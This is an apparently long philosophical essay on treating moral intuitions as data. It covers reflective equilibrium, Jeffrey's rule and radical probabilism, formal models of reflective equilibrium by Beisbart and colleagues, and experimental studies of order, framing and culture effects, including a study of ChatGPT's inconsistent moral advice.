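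In reflective equilibrium, the respondent builds the theory herself, and she may withdraw a verdict because it conflicts with the theory, even if she used that verdict to build the theory. A Solomonoff predictor can't withdraw a verdict. Once the clerk has entered the respondent's 0 for the sheriff, the predictor can still give more weight to a theory that conflicts with this verdict but fits her others, but the 0 stays in the record.

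### Adjusting principles and cases

Nelson Goodman proposed reflective equilibrium to explain how we justify inferences and the rules behind them, and Rawls later brought it into ethics (Beisbart and Brun, 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). Goodman held that we justify an inference by showing that it follows an accepted rule, and justify a rule by showing that it yields inferences we accept. When a rule and an inference conflict, we have to give up one of them. A gambler who expects red because black has come up five times usually gives up that inference once he understands the rules of probability. If a rule licensed inferences that nobody could accept, we would change the rule. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circle harmless.

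In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls treated some judgments as provisional fixed points. We are confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, so a theory of justice has to fit those judgments. We are much less sure how a society should distribute wealth, so the theory can guide us on that question. The Harvard seminar handout *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007) points out that he also dropped his 1951 ban on verdicts that a judge reached by consciously applying a principle. By 1974 he was counting first principles and abstract conditions among our considered judgments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. A respondent's record could therefore include "never use a person merely as a means" alongside her verdict on Transplant, and she might have reached that verdict simply by applying the principle.

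Norman Daniels widened the method of reflective equilibrium in 1979 by adding background theories, such as theories of the person and of how societies work. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, gives the example of a neuroscientific theory of framing effects, which might lead someone to trust a judgment less because it depended on the wording. Daniels required the background theories to have support largely independent of the moral judgments they help assess, since otherwise they would only repeat those judgments.

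### The trained eye

Philosophers of science call an observation theory-laden if its content depends on theories the observer already holds. A radiologist sees a tumour in a chest X-ray where a first-year student sees grey smudges. Moral judgments are often theory-laden too. A reader of the trolley literature notices at once whether a harm is the means of a rescue or a side effect of it, a distinction that many people have never had reason to draw.

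Training of this kind may make a judge more accurate. But a theory can also produce the verdicts that its supporters then cite as evidence for it. If a committed Kantian is about equally likely to condemn the surgeon in Transplant whether or not the surgeon acts wrongly, her verdict should hardly change anyone's mind. The same verdict from a utilitarian is much stronger evidence, because a utilitarian would find it more convenient to approve.

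One remedy is to ask people who don't have a theory. *Reflective Equilibrium*, a paper on whether the method should be individual or public, recommends using the public's judgments about cases because they are less tainted by commitment to principles than philosophers' are. This should help with theories that only philosophers hold. It helps less with religious teaching or the moral rules parents teach their children, which the public has absorbed as thoroughly as philosophers have absorbed their theories.

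Richard Boyd, a defender of moral realism, replied in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) that scientific observation is theory-laden as well. Physicists use theories to design instruments, decide which readings to discard and train students to observe. According to Boyd, this makes them more reliable observers because the theories are approximately true, and better observations then lead to better theories. Ethics could improve in the same way, with moral intuition in the role of a physicist's trained judgment. He recognised that this depends on our early moral beliefs. If they were roughly right about what is good for people, reflection could improve them, but if they were mostly wrong, each round of adjustment could build on the errors of the last.

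Boyd seems right that theory-ladenness alone doesn't disqualify an observation. But physicists have ways to detect when observers see only what their theory leads them to expect. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected by watching for slight changes in the brightness of a faint light. The American physicist Robert Wood visited his laboratory and, in the dark, secretly removed the prism that was supposed to spread the rays. Blondlot went on reporting the same results, which showed that his expectations had produced them.

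It is hard to see how anyone could run a test like Wood's in ethics. He removed the prism without changing the observer's expectations, but nobody can secretly remove the wrongness from Transplant and leave the rest of the case as it was. Physicists can also measure one quantity by methods that depend on different theories. Early in the twentieth century, Jean Perrin compared estimates of the number of molecules in a given amount of gas from phenomena as different as the jitter of tiny particles in water, radioactivity and the blue of the sky. The estimates agreed closely, which would be a strange coincidence if each reflected only the observer's assumptions. The nearest equivalent in ethics is agreement between people who started with different theories, but those people may still share an upbringing or an evolutionary history.

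Intuitions are partly independent of theory, and many utilitarians report that Transplant still strikes them as monstrous. The clerk could record both this raw reaction and the considered judgment, but the reaction may be better evidence because the judgment has had more time to adjust to the theory.

### Dating every change of mind

The simplest way to fit revisions into Solomonoff's method is to keep the old entries and add new ones. Suppose the respondent condemns the surgeon on 1 March, reads Smart in April and approves of the surgeon on 1 May. The clerk enters a 0 for March and a 1 for May, and notes what she read in between. The record remains accurate, since she did give both verdicts. The mathematics also applies unchanged, because a sequence may contain the same case many times with different answers.

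With enough data, the predictor could learn how she revises her verdicts. It might forecast that she gives up verdicts on unfamiliar cases more readily than verdicts about her own children, or that arguments change her mind for a week and then lose their effect. Philosophers can also use the dates to choose which verdicts to test a theory against. If she first met the theory in April, they can rely on her verdicts from March, which can't be a product of it.

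We can't tell from the record whether she was right in March or in May. A program that correctly predicts that Smart's argument will change her mind gains as much weight as it would for predicting a change caused by flattery or exhaustion. Her latest verdict isn't necessarily her best, since people also change their minds for the worse. Asking her which verdict she now stands by would only add a third verdict to the record.

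A philosopher might instead ask the predictor what the respondent would say if she were calm, well informed and familiar with the arguments on both sides. But then the philosopher has already decided which changes would improve her judgment, as Rawls did when he set conditions for a considered judgment.

### Judgments held at 80%

Another approach keeps a single verdict per case but lets the respondent be unsure of it. Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher of probability, worked out in the 1960s how to learn from uncertain evidence. His best-known example is a piece of cloth that looks green by candlelight but might be blue. The observer may be unable to state any further fact about the experience with certainty.

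Let H be the theory under test, E the judgment, and q the observer's confidence in E after she has considered the case. Jeffrey's rule is

new P(H) = P(H given E) × q + P(H given not-E) × (1 − q)

The reasoner works out how confident she would be in the theory if she were certain that E is true, and how confident she would be if she were certain that E is false. She then averages the two, weighting each by how likely she thinks that case is.

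Let H be the theory that it is generally wrong to harm one person as a means of saving others, and E the judgment that the surgeon in Transplant acts wrongly. Suppose the respondent gives H a probability of 0.5. The chance that the surgeon acts wrongly is 0.9 if H is true, which leaves room for exceptions, and 0.3 if H is false. Before considering the case, she should therefore give E a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.6.

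If she becomes certain of E, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.45/0.6, or 0.75. If she becomes certain that E is false, the probability of H falls to 0.05/0.4, or 0.125. If she becomes 80% sure of E, Jeffrey's rule gives 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.2, or 0.625, so her uncertain judgment still supports the theory but raises its probability only half as much as certainty would.

This is closer to reflective equilibrium, because every judgment can be revised. If she later found strong evidence against H, her confidence in both H and E would fall. But the rule takes q as given, which matters when the theory has influenced the judgment.

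Suppose she considers a new case and has no reaction to it. She has learned nothing, so her confidence in the verdict should stay at 0.6. With that value, the rule leaves H at 0.5. But suppose she has just been thinking about H, notices that it makes the verdict 90% likely, feels correspondingly confident, and reports 0.9. The rule now raises H to 0.69. If she treats two more similar cases this way, H rises to 0.81 and then to 0.87. She has counted the theory's own prediction as evidence for the theory, and with enough such cases she would become nearly certain of it without having learned anything.

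To prevent this, she can report how far the case itself moved her instead of how sure she ended up. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this kind of input virtual evidence. If her confidence in E rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the odds go from 3:2 to 4:1, so the case multiplied them by 8/3. If her attachment to the theory had already raised her confidence to 0.75, ending at 0.8 would mean the case multiplied the odds by only 4/3. Pieces of virtual evidence also give the same result in any order, whereas a series of reports of final confidence may not.

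The mathematics is easy, but most people may be unable to do the introspection. Someone who has believed a theory for twenty years probably can't tell how Transplant would have struck her without it. Any surviving dated record of her verdicts from before she learned the theory would be a better guide than her memory.

### Feedback that might be wrong

Jeffrey later denied that knowledge must rest on evidence that is certain, a position he called radical probabilism. Abram Demski, an AI alignment theorist, defended it in *Radical Probabilism*, a 2020 LessWrong post. In the usual Bayesian view, a person should change her beliefs only by becoming certain of some observation and conditioning on it. The alternative Demski defended also lets her change them in other ways, such as by thinking for longer, which is how philosophers usually change their minds.

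One requirement for learning, as opposed to drifting, is that a person shouldn't be able to predict which way her beliefs will move on average. If she expects to be 90% sure of a theory tomorrow because of what she'll learn, she already has reason to be 90% sure today. The respondent who double counts breaks this rule, because she could predict before reading the next case that her confidence in H would go up, whatever the case turned out to be.

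She can use the rule to catch that mistake without knowing the right answer, which makes it unusually useful in ethics. The rule only applies to changes she regards as learning. Someone who knows she'll be drunk tonight has no reason to adopt tonight's opinions in advance. But she may not be able to tell whether a year in a philosophy department will improve her judgment.

Later in 2020 Demski took the idea further in *Learning Normativity*, where he asked how a machine could learn norms that nobody can state perfectly. His main example is correct use of language. Speakers recognise mistakes, including their own, although no speaker or dictionary settles what is correct. A machine that only imitated people's usage would copy their mistakes too. He wanted a learner that could treat any piece of feedback as possibly wrong, including feedback about how to interpret other feedback, with no highest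 level exempt from correction.

The respondent might condemn the surgeon, then say that her verdicts after gruesome stories shouldn't count. She might later decide that she dismissed those verdicts too quickly, because a gruesome story sometimes rightly makes a victim's suffering vivid. A learner of the kind Demski describes would treat all three remarks as evidence without taking any of them as final. This is closer to what philosophers do than either the clerk's original table or Jeffrey's rule.

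*Learning Normativity* is a research agenda that focuses more on what such a learner should be able to do than on how to build one. The learner would still need some initial assumptions about how feedback tends to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating values from errors arises again here, because one account may treat her second remark as the mistake, another may treat her third as the mistake, and both may fit everything she has said.

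### Reflective equilibrium on a computer

For decades philosophers described reflective equilibrium only in words, and some doubted that it amounted to a definite method. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into a program. Their agent has a set of judgments and a theory, both made of sentences from a fixed list, and fixed logical relations connect the sentences. The agent tries to maximise a weighted sum of three scores:

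- *Account* measures how closely the theory's implications match the agent's current judgments.
- *Systematicity* is higher for theories with fewer principles and more implications.
- *Faithfulness* falls when the agent drops or reverses judgments it held at the start.

In the main examples the weights are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. The agent first picks the theory with the best total given its current judgments, then the judgments with the best total given that theory, and repeats until nothing changes. Each round either improves the total or leaves everything as it was, and there are finitely many combinations, so the process always stops.

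One example has seven sentences, of which 1 and 2 are rival principles. The first principle implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6, while the second implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. The agent begins by accepting sentences 3 to 7, which are consistent with each other, but neither principle implies all of them.

| Stage | Theory | Accepts | Denies | No view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none chosen yet | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | | 1, 2 |
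| First round | 2 and 3 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 4 | |
| Second round | 2 | 2, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 4 | 3 |

Nothing changes after the second round. The agent has reversed its judgment on sentence 4 because of a theory it adopted to explain the other judgments, much as Smart did. It has also dropped sentence 3, which conflicts with nothing, only because the theory doesn't imply it. That decision is very close. Dropping sentence 3 improves the account score by 1/49 and reduces the faithfulness score by 3/49, so it is worthwhile only if account has more than three times the weight of faithfulness. Here it has three and a half times.

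The result also depends on chance. In the first round, sentences 1 and 7 would have made an equally good theory, and the program breaks such ties at random. If it had chosen them, the agent would have ended with principle 1, accepting 4 and denying 6. So two agents with the same starting judgments and weights can reach opposite conclusions about 4 and 6, with equally good scores.

Beisbart and colleagues then ran 500 simulations from random starting judgments. In 95% of them, the agent reached the best total score available from its starting point. Three quarters of those end points were full equilibria, in which the theory implies exactly the judgments the agent holds. When they varied the weights at random, the agent reached the best score 88% of the time, and 65% of those end points were full equilibria. These results answer the complaint that the method is too vague to carry out, though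 the model uses only seven sentences and "best" refers only to the model's own score.

Faithfulness has the smallest weight of the three in these examples, but the method needs it. If faithfulness had no weight, an agent could adopt any single principle, even "Everything is permissible", accept exactly what follows from it, and get a perfect total score. The program prevents this by always comparing the agent's current judgments with the starting ones, which it stores and never revises. This makes the model more like the clerk's method than it first seems. The starting judgments serve as data, the final judgments are a corrected version of that data, and the weight on faithfulness represents how much error the agent expects in the data, much like the assumed error rate when scoring theories by length and fit.

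The measure of systematicity gives any theory with only one principle the top score, however little follows from it. Program length would not have this flaw. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) checked how often this leads to trivial results, in which the agent ends with one judgment and a one-principle theory. According to the appendix *Trivial Endpoints*, such results make up about 1% of the best-scoring states in the original model and up to 8% in simplified versions.

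### How much depends on the start

Freivogel and Cacean ran the model on a much larger scale, with many different weights and sets of sentences, and compared it with three variants. The original squares the penalties for mismatches, so that small mismatches hardly matter, whereas two variants count them in proportion. Two variants also restrict the agent to small changes at each step, which is more realistic for a person, who can't survey every possible theory. The chapters *Global Optima and Fixed Points* and *Consistency* report these results:

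| Version of the model | End points with the best available score | Best-scoring states that some run reaches | End points still inconsistent after an inconsistent start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 49% | 54% |
| Proportional penalties | 73% | 33% | 58% |
| Small steps | 33% | 27% | 55% |
| Small steps, proportional penalties | 45% | 14% | 36% |

Agents that began with consistent judgments kept them consistent in 96% to 99% of end points. In three of the four versions, more than half of the end points reached from contradictory judgments were still contradictory (last column), which critics of the method would call garbage in, garbage out. These figures count each distinct end point once. Counting runs instead makes little difference to the original version, but in the bottom row's version only about 9% of runs then end in contradiction, because few runs lead to its inconsistent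 end points.

The percentages average over all the weights that Freivogel and Cacean tried, including some that few philosophers would choose. With proportional penalties, the agent always removes the contradictions if account has more weight than faithfulness, and never does if faithfulness has more. *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, another appendix, proves correspondingly that the best-scoring states are all full equilibria when account outweighs faithfulness, and that their judgments stay as close to the start as possible when faithfulness outweighs account. In the original model, the outcome changes gradually as the weights change. A figure such as 54% therefore depends as much on the range of weights tried as on reflective equilibrium, and Freivogel and Cacean decline to draw any general conclusion about how well the models perform.

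This helps with an old dispute about whether the method is too conservative. The method can be as conservative or as radical as one likes, depending on the weights. But the model doesn't determine the weights, so two people who choose different ones can defend different conclusions from the same judgments.

Agreement between people is even harder to reach. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) modelled a community in which each member was guaranteed to reach equilibrium. Even with many constraints on how the members deliberated, the community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria. Defenders of the method can reply, as Brophy does on their behalf, that we can still compare equilibria by their scope, simplicity and fit with the facts, as scientists compare theories. This will eliminate some of them, but it would eliminate neither end point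 in the seven-sentence example, because the two are mirror images.

### Starting from bad judgments

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a more basic objection in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagined someone whose considered judgments include the claim that people are morally required to kill at random occasionally. He isn't hasty, frightened or misinformed, and he feels quite sure. He follows the method without a mistake and reaches an equilibrium that still includes the claim. It is hard to believe that he is justified in accepting it.

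An obvious answer is that the killer's judgment should never have entered the process, because he had no good reason to hold it. Kelly and McGrath would agree, but then the method can justify conclusions only when the starting judgments are already reasonable. A theory of justification has to explain what makes them reasonable, and equilibrium doesn't explain that. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, which defends the method, describes Rawls's considered judgments as made in ideal circumstances "and without errors". Taken literally, this would exclude the killer's judgment, but only someone who already knew which judgments were errors could apply the test.

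Supporters of wide reflective equilibrium hope that background theories will correct someone who holds a strange conviction. For instance, psychologists might find that the conviction came from a head injury. That would give the person a reason to doubt it, provided they also accept that convictions caused this way are unreliable. But if the conviction has no unusual cause, or if the person's views about causes are equally strange, the background theories may leave it in place.

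A better reply is that justification doesn't come from coherence alone. Catherine Elgin, whose work Beisbart and colleagues draw on, holds that our initial commitments have some credibility of their own, which helps justify the views we end up with. On this view, reflective equilibrium improves on beliefs that already have some credibility, but can't create justification from nothing. Statistics is useful despite having the same limitation, since even a careful analysis of invented measurements proves nothing.

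This concedes Kelly and McGrath's main point but leaves open which judgments have the credibility. Seeming true to someone can't be enough, contrary to Huemer's phenomenal conservatism, because random killing does seem right to this man. Perhaps a judgment gains credibility when many people make it independently and loses it when nearly everyone else disagrees. That would count against the killer's judgment, since his neighbours would be horrified. It would have done much less to discredit a free citizen's acceptance of slavery in Aristotle's Athens, because his neighbours would mostly have agreed with him.

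## Experiments on how far intuitions shift with order, culture and persuasion

When many people condemn the surgeon in Transplant, their agreement is better evidence if they would still have condemned the surgeon had they read the cases in a different order, grown up in another country, or heard a good argument for the other side. Since about 2001, experimenters have been testing whether these factors change people's intuitions.

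Random variation in a verdict limits how accurately anyone can predict it. If the verdict depends on which case came before, a predictor can learn the pattern, as long as whoever records the verdicts also records the order of the cases. A predictor can also learn that a verdict depends on what an adviser said, but then whoever chooses the advice has some control over the data.

### The man who always knows the temperature

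Reliabilists hold that a person knows something if she has a true belief that comes from a reliable process. In 1990 Keith Lehrer published a counterexample, the Truetemp case. In the version most experimenters use, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that he is always right about the temperature around him. He has no idea this has happened. One day he believes it is 71 degrees in his room, and it is. Reliabilism implies that he knows this, but Lehrer thought he doesn't.

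Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, gave about 220 undergraduates the Truetemp case along with other cases in varying orders. The students rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that Charles knows the temperature. The average was 2.8 when his case came first. It fell to 2.4 after a clear example of knowledge, in which a chemist has read in a leading journal that two disinfectants make a poisonous gas, and rose to 3.2 after a case in which a man's "special feeling" about a coin toss happened to be right. The students apparently judged Charles by contrast with the case they had just read. Swain and colleagues concluded that philosophers who rely on intuitions "can no longer rest comfortably in their armchairs". They also noticed that Lehrer's book discusses ordinary examples of knowledge just before it introduces Truetemp, so Lehrer might have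 unintentionally influenced his readers' verdicts.

The effect has not replicated well. *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reported failed attempts to reproduce it, and three larger online experiments followed. In the first, 1,626 people gave average ratings of 3.61 when the Charles case came first, 3.47 when it came after the chemist case and 3.53 when it came after the gambler case. The drop after the chemist case is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the drop after the gambler case is in the opposite direction to the original effect.

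The second experiment asked 740 people for a yes or a no. This time 39% said that Charles knows the temperature when they read only his case, and 57% said so after reading the gambler's case. Jennifer Wright had found something similar in 2010. But in her experiment people were least likely to say he knows after reading a case about fake barns (26%), whereas in the repetition that case raised the figure to 52%. The third experiment used Lehrer's own wording, in which a surgeon implants a thermometer in Charles's head, and found no reliable effect of order among 555 people, so Lehrer probably didn't bias his readers' verdicts.

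A record of intuitions about this case could omit the order of presentation with little or no loss. The wording may matter more. Among participants who saw no other case first, 39% said the man with the rewired brain had knowledge, and 61% said the man with the implant did. These were separate samples, and the longer version explicitly describes the process as reliable, so the two groups may have been answering slightly different questions. But the difference is larger than any that order produced in these experiments.

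### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Order effects in trolley cases are more robust. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man into the boxcar's path. Most people accept diverting the boxcar but reject pushing the man. But people who read Push first judge Switch more harshly. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* reviews this effect across several studies.

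Philosophers often object that such experiments test untrained people, whose opinions are a poor basis for judging philosophy. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this objection in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* by comparing professional philosophers with other academics and with non-academics. They used trolley cases, cases that contrast doing harm with failing to prevent it, and cases of moral luck, such as two drunk drivers of whom only one hits somebody. The order of the cases shifted the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts.

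The order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers endorsed. At the end, participants were asked whether using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. The doctrine of double effect says it is, and many philosophers use the doctrine to explain why Switch is permissible and Push isn't. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of two pairs of cases favoured endorsing it, the figure was 70%, and when the order of both favoured rejecting it, the figure was 28%. Schwitzgebel suspected that philosophers were choosing principles to justify verdicts that the order had influenced.

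This would be a problem for reflective equilibrium, because it relies on principles to correct verdicts about cases. But a second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), did not replicate the result. It tested 497 philosophers and 921 other academics, and 59% of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine if Switch came first, compared with 62% if it came second. The choice of scenario did have an effect, though. Some participants read Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim, instead of Push. Of the philosophers who read Drop, 32% later said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is morally better than harming them at a distance, compared with 22% of those who read Push.

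The effect on the cases themselves did survive. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad):

| Case | Average when first | Average when second | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

To encourage careful thought, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, typically 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first case. The extra thought made them less likely to rate the two cases as equally bad, but the order affected them just as much. The order effect was also no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley literature, claimed expertise in it, or reported having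 held a stable opinion beforehand. Among professors who specialise in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The shift for other philosophers was smaller, from 42% to 52%, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

A minute and a half is still very little time for a philosopher to think about a case, since a philosopher may spend a year on an article about just one. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves doubted that Judith Jarvis Thomson would change her mind about Switch because of what she had just read, but they found no level of expertise at which the effect went away.

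### "Saved" and "will die"

The same participants also chose between two responses to a disease that was expected to kill 800 people. One would save 200 for certain. The other had a one in four chance of saving everybody and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Half of the participants read the same outcomes described in terms of how many people would die. A second scenario, about a nuclear meltdown, worked the same way. On the first scenario they saw, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths, and 32% when they mentioned people saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

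Some psychologists think this could be a reasonable response to the wording, since "200 people will be saved" may suggest that at least 200 will be, and "600 people will die" that at least 600 will. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second scenario, but answers there moved closer to an even split.

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann run a broader test of five framing effects. Framing clearly influenced moral philosophers only in the gamble. Laypeople also responded to the wording of a case where Carl can save five swimmers by luring a shark towards himself, past a fisherman whom it will kill. They agreed more that he should do it when the sentence ended with the five being saved than when it ended with the fisherman being killed. Philosophers may have a real advantage here, although over all five cases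 the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Horvath and Wiegmann find this little comfort, since nobody can tell by reflection alone where philosophers will do better.

### What the clerk should do about order

These effects are biases, because they push many people the same way, and a predictor can use them. If half of the respondents see each order and the clerk records which, the log loss for forecasting whether someone will rate Push and Switch the same falls by about 0.04 bits per answer. Knowing the wording of the gamble lowers the log loss for the philosophers' answers by about 0.17 bits each. If a clause about either effect takes 30 bits, the clause about order saves more bits than it takes after roughly 840 answers, and the clause about wording does so after roughly 180. A predictor with a long enough record would therefore include both.

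People who want the truth about Switch have to count the order effect as error. Sinhababu points out in *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions* that contradictory moral beliefs count against the process that produces them, whichever of the beliefs is true. In the 2015 study, 24% rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. Because the order was assigned at random, at least about 21 in every 100 people would have answered differently in the other order. Each of them is wrong in one of the two orders, whether or not the cases really are equally bad. The order effect therefore accounts for at least 10 wrong answers in 100, on average across the two orders. An error rate that high can change which theory wins, as in the earlier comparison of a short theory with a longer one.

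The clerk can shuffle the cases separately for each respondent, so that order effects act more like noise and no longer push the whole record one way. But the average rating for Switch would then be about 3.7, halfway between the averages for the two orders, and nobody has shown that this midpoint is more accurate than either. The clerk could also use only each person's first verdict. That removes the influence of the other cases in the questionnaire, but not of anything the person read before taking it.

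The order of cases could also have shaped the views of philosophers as a whole. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's report, the philosopher Mike Otsuka recalled raising this possibility in 2008 about the "loop" cases, in which the side track leads back to the five and only the body of the one stops the trolley. Most moral philosophers think turning the trolley is permissible in these cases. Thomson introduced them alongside the ordinary trolley case, and Otsuka wondered whether her readers would have judged differently if they had first met a loop case alongside one like Push. When he taught undergraduates the cases in that order and asked for a show of hands, most of those who gave an opinion judged his own loop case impermissible, though this is weak evidence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also looked briefly at published papers and saw no strong link between the order of the cases and the author's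 conclusion.

### Jill's Buick in 23 countries

Early experiments on culture produced some of the most alarming results. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave students at an American university a Gettier-style story. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so he thinks that she drives an American car. Unknown to him, someone has stolen the Buick and she has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

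| Students' background | Number | "Really knows" |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 66 | 26% |
| East Asian | 23 | 57% |
| Indian subcontinent | 23 | 61% |

If these figures had been right, Gettier's refutation of the old definition of knowledge might have reflected a Western habit of speech. But a sample of 23 leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and several teams that later repeated the study found no such difference. Edouard Machery, Stich and colleagues then tested Gettier-style cases in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, and later in 23 countries and 17 languages. They found that people in very different cultures tend to deny knowledge in such cases. The 2001 study also found that Americans and Indians differ on whether a visitor to a zoo knows that the animal in front of him is a zebra and not a disguised mule, and that difference does seem to be real.

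The largest study of sacrificial dilemmas is *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020). The participants were volunteers who visited a website, so they don't represent their countries' populations. They judged Switch, a loop case and a footbridge case like Push. In every country, people were most willing to sacrifice the one person in Switch and least willing in the footbridge case. On average, about 81% accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case, though the levels varied a good deal between countries. People were less willing to accept the sacrifice in countries where it is hard to leave one's friends and find new ones, perhaps because refusing to sacrifice anybody shows that one is a loyal friend.

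Given this result, a predictor could store one ranking of the three cases for everybody and add a number for each country. Verdicts from Brazil would then help it forecast verdicts from Japan, which they couldn't do if each culture had its own ranking. The agreement is weaker evidence about ethics. Awad and colleagues attributed the common ranking to basic features of human thinking, and a feature that people everywhere share could still lead to wrong verdicts.

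### Machery and Knobe on the same record

Machery drew a pessimistic conclusion in his book *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), although he had led the studies that found agreement about Gettier cases. He argued that the judgments philosophers elicit with cases often vary with culture or presentation because the cases describe bizarre situations and separate things that normally go together. In ordinary life, for example, killing an innocent patient does not save five others, so we have had no chance to adapt our habits of judgment to a case in which it does. Machery therefore expected similar problems even with cases that nobody had yet tested.

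He had two further arguments for people who are sure their own judgments are reliable. If others who are equally well placed to judge disagree with them, it would be dogmatic to assume that the others are wrong. And if the others merely have a different concept of knowledge or responsibility, philosophers need a reason to study their own concept instead of somebody else's. He recommended suspending judgment in most such cases and giving up on philosophical questions that can't be answered without intuitive judgments.

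Joshua Knobe (2021), one of the founders of experimental philosophy, reviewed the evidence in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* and concluded nearly the opposite. He admits that he would have wrongly predicted a large effect in every experiment he reviews. One group of researchers looked at 14 cases in which philosophers had suspected a difference between men and women, and found a difference in only one, about whether a person can know that she isn't a brain in a vat.

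Another example concerns names. Suppose the only thing John has heard about Gödel is that he proved a famous theorem. In fact a man called Schmidt proved it, and Gödel stole the manuscript. When John says "Gödel", is he talking about the thief or the man who proved the theorem? Most philosophers answer that he means the thief. In 2004 Machery and colleagues found that Western participants were divided, while a strong majority of East Asian participants said he means the man who proved the theorem. When Knobe pooled the data from that study and the later ones, which used this story and similar ones, 56% of the Western answers and 45% of the Asian ones agreed with the philosophers. The difference between the cultures is real but small, and the answers within each culture are split almost evenly.

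Verdicts can be stable in this way and still be false. In a large cross-cultural study, participants read about a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens, and said whether anyone in it could have free will. About 47% said yes and 53% said no, with no significant difference between regions of the world. About half of the participants therefore seem to have been wrong, whichever answer is right. Knobe accepts this, and argues only that such conflicts probably come from something common to human minds that inclines people toward both answers, rather than from a peculiarity of one culture.

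He also concedes that personality and thinking style affect intuitions on some questions. People who do well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers are more likely to share philosophers' intuitions about Gettier cases, to think that determinism rules out free will, and to give utilitarian answers to trolley dilemmas. People with more empathic concern are more drawn to rules against harming. Someone's score on that test might help a little in predicting her view of free will, though her country would hardly help.

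Florian Cova led a project that repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy and confirmed about three quarters of them, a much better record than psychology's. This result mainly shows that experimental philosophers do sound work. People often cite it in support of Knobe, but whether a replication supports stability depends on what the study varied. A replication supports stability if changing a morally relevant detail in a story changes people's verdicts in the same way in every sample, but it supports instability if changing the order of the stories changes the verdicts in every sample.

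The later evidence on culture favours Knobe fairly clearly. The evidence on order and framing is harder for him to explain, because the effects on Switch and on the disease gamble are large, have been replicated, and appear in philosophers. He treats framing effects as inconsistencies, possibly stable across cultures, between answers to differently worded questions. That seems a fair description of the psychology, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to take the gamble. Machery's general argument also looks too strong, since Truetemp is about as bizarre as philosophical cases get and order hardly affects people's verdicts on it. Someone who uses verdicts as data would do better to test each kind of case separately than to rely on Knobe's or Machery's general conclusion.

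### Advice from a chatbot

In the experiments so far, the people who chose the order or the wording didn't care which answer participants gave. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl (2023) studied the effect of advice in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. They asked an early version of ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed one of these answers to each of 767 Americans, who judged either a case like Switch or one like Push.

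The participants' judgments shifted towards whichever advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it. Because the advice was randomly assigned, many of them must have been wrong.

In this experiment the same source supplied opposite arguments about the same case, and people tended to accept whichever one they got. A participant who had weighed both might have reached a different judgment. This makes it harder to defend the shifts on the grounds that the advice contained reasons and people *should* respond to reasons. That defense is more plausible for J. J. C. Smart's readers, who also changed their minds about the sheriff and the innocent man after reading an argument, which is not usually considered a bias.

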